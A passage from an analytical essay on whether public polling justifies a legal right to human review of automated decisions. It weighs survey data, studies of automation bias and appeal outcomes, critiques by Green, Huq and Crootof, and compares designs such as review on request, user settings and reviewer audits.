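| California privacy regulations (from 1 January 2027) | California residents | An opt-out, or a human appeal if the business prefers | Opt-out before or during processing; appeal after the decision | Businesses that the state's privacy law covers |
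| New York City Local Law 144 (since July 2023) | Job candidates who live in the city | Instructions for requesting another process, which the employer may refuse | At least ten business days before the employer uses the tool | Employers and employment agencies |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 (since August 2023) | Users in the EU | A feed without profiling | At any time | Platforms and search engines with 45 million EU users |
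| AI Act, Article 86 (probably usable from December 2027) | People whom a high-risk system's output seriously affects | An explanation | After the decision | The organisation that used the system |

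## Whether public preference supports a right to human review

When 79 percent of Americans support a legal right to a person if an AI decides against them, it is tempting to conclude that legislators should create one. That conclusion needs more than a survey. It needs four premises:

1. Most people want human review of automated decisions.
2. They know roughly what it involves, and would still want it if they had to bear the costs.
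3. A human reviewer gives them what they want.
4. The law should secure what people want in this way.

A legislator who accepts all four claims has a good argument for a right to human review. If one of them is false, there may still be a case for the right, but it has to be based on something other than polling.

### Whether most people want review

Polls on this subject tend to group together people who want different things. In Pew's survey, 46 percent of respondents wanted no AI in insurance claims, and only 38 percent chose AI with final review by a human. People in the first group aren't asking for human review of the software's decisions, because they don't want software to decide claims.

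They would presumably still prefer a review to nothing, though, so 84 percent want a human at least to check. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, more than half of them students at a technical university in Zurich, how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75, and over 30 percent answered 100, even though the same people were fairly positive about algorithms in general.

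So most people would probably want human review if it cost nothing and replaced nothing. This is a rather weak claim. When BCG's respondents could pick only two of six safeguards, about a third picked appeal with human review, and about as many picked performance reports or audits.

### Whether support for a free right tells a legislator anything

A legal right to human review would cost money because someone has to pay the reviewers. That money may come from borrowers' fees or from the budget for better software. Respondents to the Johns Hopkins survey weren't asked whether they would accept either.

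Its figure of 79 percent is still useful to a legislator. It suggests that few people object to the idea in principle and that a law would meet little public resistance, at least until people had to pay for it.

Leaving out the cost may also matter less here than it would for a human option, because a review costs money only when somebody asks for it. Suppose a bank gets 40,000 loan applications a year and refuses 10,000 of them. If 6 percent of the people refused ask for a review, and each review takes a $50-an-hour employee two hours, the bank spends $60,000 a year, or $1.50 per application, which is a small cost for a survey to leave out. These numbers are invented, except that 6 percent is roughly the rate at which TikTok's users complain.

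By contrast, if an employer has 40,000 applicants for ten jobs and one in ten of those it rejects asks for a two-hour review, the reviews would take about 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four employees.

No participant in the surveys and experiments described so far had to pay for a review, and even the prices in Bambauer and Risch's experiment were hypothetical.

People may also not know what a human review would give them. Wang and colleagues' job seekers valued a review about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who could correct a set of forecasts made them slightly worse on average, and most participants still wanted humans to monitor algorithms. The researchers can't tell whether participants were unaware of the lost accuracy or thought it worth accepting. Nobody told participants how accurate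 they had been, so most were probably unaware.

A poll that presents human review as free gives legislators a reason to find out what reviews cost and whether they work, but it can't replace that investigation. Voters rarely know the price of what they support. Most people who favour jury trials couldn't say what one costs, and this doesn't seem to be an argument against juries. But the case for juries doesn't rest on polls.

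### Whether reviewers correct mistakes

People who ask for a review usually hope, among other things, that someone will correct a wrong decision. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that humans can do this reliably. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the software, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all 41 assume people can oversee algorithms, and that most of the evidence suggests people can't.

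Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems. Green cites a study in which London police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override software that assesses defendants' risk, but frequently to detain people it recommended releasing. Explanations of how the software reached its answer don't reliably help, and can make people trust a wrong answer more. Organisations also tend to adopt software because it predicts better than their employees, and then expect those employees to spot its mistakes.

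In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq adds the example of the federal sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the guidelines no longer bound judges, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made the predictions less accurate overall.

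Sele and Chugunova used Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting task, in which participants predict students' ranks on a maths test from short profiles. Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to receive forecasts from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected forecasts that never differed by more than 2 percentiles. They randomly assigned 108 people to submit the forecasts unchanged and allowed the other 184 to adjust them. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy.

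| | Forecasts fixed | Forecasts adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in submitted forecasts, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

People who could adjust the forecasts were more willing to use the model and more confident in the result, which was slightly worse, with an extra error of 0.6 percentiles. They also adjusted the worst forecasts less often and by less, which is more worrying. They changed 60 percent of the forecasts that were at least 26 percentiles off, by an average of 9.6 percentiles, and 64 percent of the forecasts with smaller errors, by an average of 11.3.

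A fairly innocent explanation for this is that the forecasts were badly wrong for students who had done surprisingly well or badly given their profiles, and the participants saw only the profiles. A bank's reviewer who sees only the data the software used will often be in the same position. The reviewer has a much better chance of catching a mistake if Ines can tell them about a second job that the application form had no box for.

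Seeing the software's answer can also affect people's judgment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after making their judgment. Incorrect support affected their decisions. Green cites evidence that people can work better with an algorithm if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. That is difficult in an appeal, because the reviewer already knows that the software's answer was no. A bank could at least hide the score and the reasons until the reviewer had read the file.

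Not everyone defers to software, however. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment with 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73 percent of applicants. Chance determined which model's score the admissions officers saw. This let the researchers measure how far officers relied on the score without deliberately giving anyone a bad one:

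$$\text{Reliance} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(a^H) - Y(a^L)\right]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, $a^H$ is the higher of two scores the applicant might get, and $a^L$ is the lower. If the university admitted 40 percent of applicants when shown the higher score and 30 percent when shown the lower, reliance would be 0.10. Lee and colleagues found little evidence that a higher score improved an applicant's chances, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

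These officers worked in good conditions, with recommendation letters that the models hadn't used and a score that the university had presented as a rough guide to where to direct their attention. An employee with a credit score and five minutes to decide might behave quite differently. The experiment also can't show that the officers decided well, since there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit. But it is evidence against the idea that people inevitably follow a model's score.

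Most of this evidence concerns people who work alongside software on every case. Someone reviewing an appeal instead considers one disputed decision, an objection, and perhaps some new facts. Green doubts that this kind of review works either, and some of his reasons are hard to dispute. People have to ask for it after the harm is done, many lack the means or knowledge to do so, and a remedy can take a long time. He also expects reviewers to override the software badly, but his evidence for this comes mostly from people judging predictions without an applicant to point out mistakes.

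The results of real appeals are harder to interpret. Online platforms reversed 30 percent of the decisions that European users appealed, so reviews do change outcomes, but nobody knows how many of those reversals were right.

### Who appeals and who wins

The American government refused housing assistance to Catherine Taylor of Arkansas after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious employee investigated. Huq finds the case troubling but thinks it is a poor guide to policy, because people whose claims the software correctly refused will appeal too, and some will lie. He expects who appeals to depend more on wealth, education and social class than on the strength of the case. A reviewer who can't tell wrongful refusals from correct ones will fix some errors and make new ones.

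Whether reviews reduce the total number of errors depends on how many of each kind appeal and win. They do so if

$$W \cdot a_W \cdot s_W > R \cdot a_R \cdot s_R$$

where $W$ and $R$ are the numbers of people wrongly and rightly refused, $a$ is the share of each group who appeal, and $s$ is the share of those appeals that succeed.

Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 100 people and rightly refuses 900, and that half of the first group and a tenth of the second group appeal. The results of those appeals depend on the reviewer.

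| Invented data | Careful reviewer | Soft-hearted reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who win | 35 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Rightly refused people who win | 18 of 90 | 54 of 90 |
| Share of all appeals that succeed | 38% | 67% |
| Wrong decisions after review (100 before) | 83 | 114 |

The soft-hearted reviewer increases the bank's total number of wrong decisions, which is what Huq fears. Any applicant would still prefer her, and a regulator who looked only at how many appeals succeed might think her the better safeguard.

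But this count gives a wrongful refusal the same weight as a bad loan. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad, the total harm falls from 200 to 148 with the careful reviewer and to 174 with the soft-hearted one, so either reviewer is better than none. Huq's objection therefore depends partly on how much a wrongful refusal matters. It is strongest where benefits are limited, as with subsidised flats, because a flat that goes to someone like Elizabeth is one that someone like Catherine doesn't get.

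Applicants may also value a hearing for its own sake, in which case a reviewer could satisfy them without making decisions more accurate. Huq is sceptical of this too. He points out that going before a hurried official who ranks you can be humiliating, and that some people may find an impersonal machine less demeaning. He suspects that the demand for a human may be little more than "an aesthetic preference" about how people deal with the state.

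That seems too dismissive, given how many participants in the loan experiments wanted someone to talk to. But he is right that a human reviewer doesn't guarantee dignity, as Kim's silent reviewer showed. A human reviewer can probably give people much of what they want if she listens, accepts new facts and has the power to change the decision, but she gives them very little if she just glances at the score and agrees with it.

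### From a preference to a right

Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the MABA-MABA trap and think that legislators often make it. The name comes from lists that engineers once made of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Legislators see that software is inflexible and people are flexible, so they add a person and expect the two to make up for each other's weaknesses. But the person may slow the software down without improving its decisions, or the software may work too fast for the person to think.

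The reviewer may also take the blame. In 2017 the American destroyer *John McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain had switched it to manual mode, not knowing that this removed some safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

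Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. A bank that got into trouble over its software could blame its reviewers in the same way, even if they had no say in choosing the software.

Crootof and colleagues accept human involvement, but they want legislators to decide what the human is for and to regulate the person and the software together. A reviewer meant to correct errors needs evidence and time, while one meant to hear people out has to meet or telephone them. If the law grants only "human review", each company will decide which kind that means, and will probably choose the cheaper one.

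Huq goes further and rejects a general right to a human decision. He writes mainly about governments, and would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He judges a system by whether it works acceptably as a whole. A wrongful conviction, for example, doesn't by itself show that the criminal courts are unjust. If software keeps making the same mistake, he would rather have the agency fix the software than correct the mistake for one applicant at a time, because individual corrections might even delay the repair. Human review may also be pointless when the law specifies in advance which facts count, as when someone who broke a 50-mile-an-hour limit argues that she was driving sensibly.

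He also cites Flint, Michigan, as an example of what can happen when officials follow the public's preference for human judgment. The city had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 it gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer defective pipes.

An audit that improves the software next year won't house Catherine Taylor, who needs somewhere to live now. An agency can also both audit its software and hear appeals, since appeals may show it where the software goes wrong. Huq accepts that they might, but still worries that money spent on individual reviews isn't available for testing the system, which is a fair concern for a small benefits office.

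Bambauer and Risch argue that policy has to weigh consumers' views. In their experiment, slightly more than half of people chose the algorithm, and a law that put a human in charge of every decision would override their choice. A right to review on request mostly avoids this problem. Someone who likes the software's quick answer can accept it without requesting a review, although she may pay a little towards other people's reviews.

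If consumers' views can count in favor of a right to human review, they can also count against it. Suppose next year's poll finds that only 30 percent still want human review. The disabled Dutch driver whose permit the scan car can't detect would still need someone to cancel her fines. Most drivers don't have her problem and might vote to end human review to save money, and one purpose of rights is to protect people like her from such a vote.

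I think the best reason for a right to review is the harm a wrong decision does to the person who gets it, whether or not most people sympathise. That reason has little to do with public preference, so polls and experiments are more useful for designing the right than for justifying it. They show, for instance, that people care about speed and about being able to add new information.

Giving people what they ask for can also reassure them too much. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the chance to adjust forecasts made people more confident and their forecasts less accurate. Green thinks policies that promise human oversight do the same, making officials and the public comfortable with software that nobody should use. If so, a right to review could be popular partly because it makes a bad system easier to accept.

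### The same argument for settings

Public preference supports offering settings somewhat better than it supports human review. Many people want settings, though only about half of Americans preferred a personal filter to a rule for everyone when Jhaver and Zhang had them choose between the two. It also matters less if the preference is uninformed, because someone who tries a topic filter and finds it tedious can stop using it after ten minutes. When a setting affects only the user's own feed, nobody needs to settle what most people want, because each person can choose how much politics to see.

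It is less clear that settings give people what they want. A slider may barely change the feed, and users have trouble telling whether it has changed anything. Settings also can't undo a past decision, such as the one to refuse Ines a loan.

The work is a more serious objection, because it falls on the user, who also tends to get the blame. If Ines's agent buys the wrong ticket, the company can point to a confirmation setting that she never turned on. Much like the Detroit detectives, she is then the person closest to the mistake, though the people who designed the system had far more control over it.

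Legislators could address some of this by requiring safe defaults, so that an agent asks before spending money unless the user tells it not to. They could also make the company responsible for mistakes that a reasonable default would have prevented, whatever settings the user chose, so that settings add to the user's protection without excusing the company.

### Designs for a law

The simplest way to combine human review with settings is to offer review for high-stakes decisions and settings for low-stakes ones that recur. Ines could ask a person to reconsider her loan decision, and she could adjust her news feed herself. Reviewers would then handle the decisions where mistakes do the most harm, and the platform wouldn't need an employee to re-examine the order of the posts in her feed.

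That rule would deny her a review of her removed joke because little is at stake, even though no setting will bring the post back. A better rule would give her a review of any decision that goes against her and that she can't change herself, with a more thorough review when the stakes are higher. A refused loan might justify a conversation with an experienced employee, and a removed joke might justify two minutes of somebody's attention.

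Green sorts decisions differently, by how much human discretion they need and how far anyone can trust the algorithm.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only humans, with software where research shows that it helps | Only humans |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only humans, with software where research shows that it helps |

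Green's scheme is for government agencies, but it is useful here because it separates discretion from stakes. Deciding whether a post is a joke or a threat takes judgment, even if little depends on the answer. Ines's loan depends on whether the bank copied her income correctly, but checking that takes hardly any judgment. Platforms can't have people judge every post, so review on request is a compromise between the human judgment that moderation needs and the amount platforms can afford.

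Green would also require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to publish its reasons and evidence from experiments that its staff can oversee the software, and then to get public approval. One of his models is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission for surveillance technology.

| Design | Does it help someone already refused? | Does it help people who never ask? | Main weakness |
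|---|---|---|---|
| Review on request | Yes, if the reviewer listens and can change the decision | No | Many people don't know or don't bother |
| A human in every high-stakes decision | Only if someone reopens the case | Yes, if the human catches mistakes | Cost, and deference to the software |
| Settings | No | Only through good defaults | Work and blame fall on the user |
| Public approval before use (Green) | No | Yes | Approval can't catch every later mistake |
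| A right to well-calibrated software (Huq) | Only if someone reopens the case | Yes | Some people still get wrong decisions |

If a reviewer found a fault in an automated system, the law could require the organisation to look for everyone else the fault had affected and decide their cases again. For example, the Dutch housing software that miscalculated Jason's income may have done the same to other people. Such a requirement would partly address Huq's complaint that appeals favour people with money and education, because one person's appeal would also help people who never made one.

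The law could also require organisations to test their reviewers. An organisation could slip a few cases with known mistakes into the reviewers' work and publish how many they caught. A regulator would learn more from that figure than from the share of appeals that succeed. The organisation could also have reviewers check a random sample of refusals that nobody had challenged. In the invented example, 860 of the bank's 1,000 refused applicants never appealed, and 50 of those should have got their loans. A sample of 100 would include about six of them, enough for a careful reviewer to notice that the bank should look for the rest.
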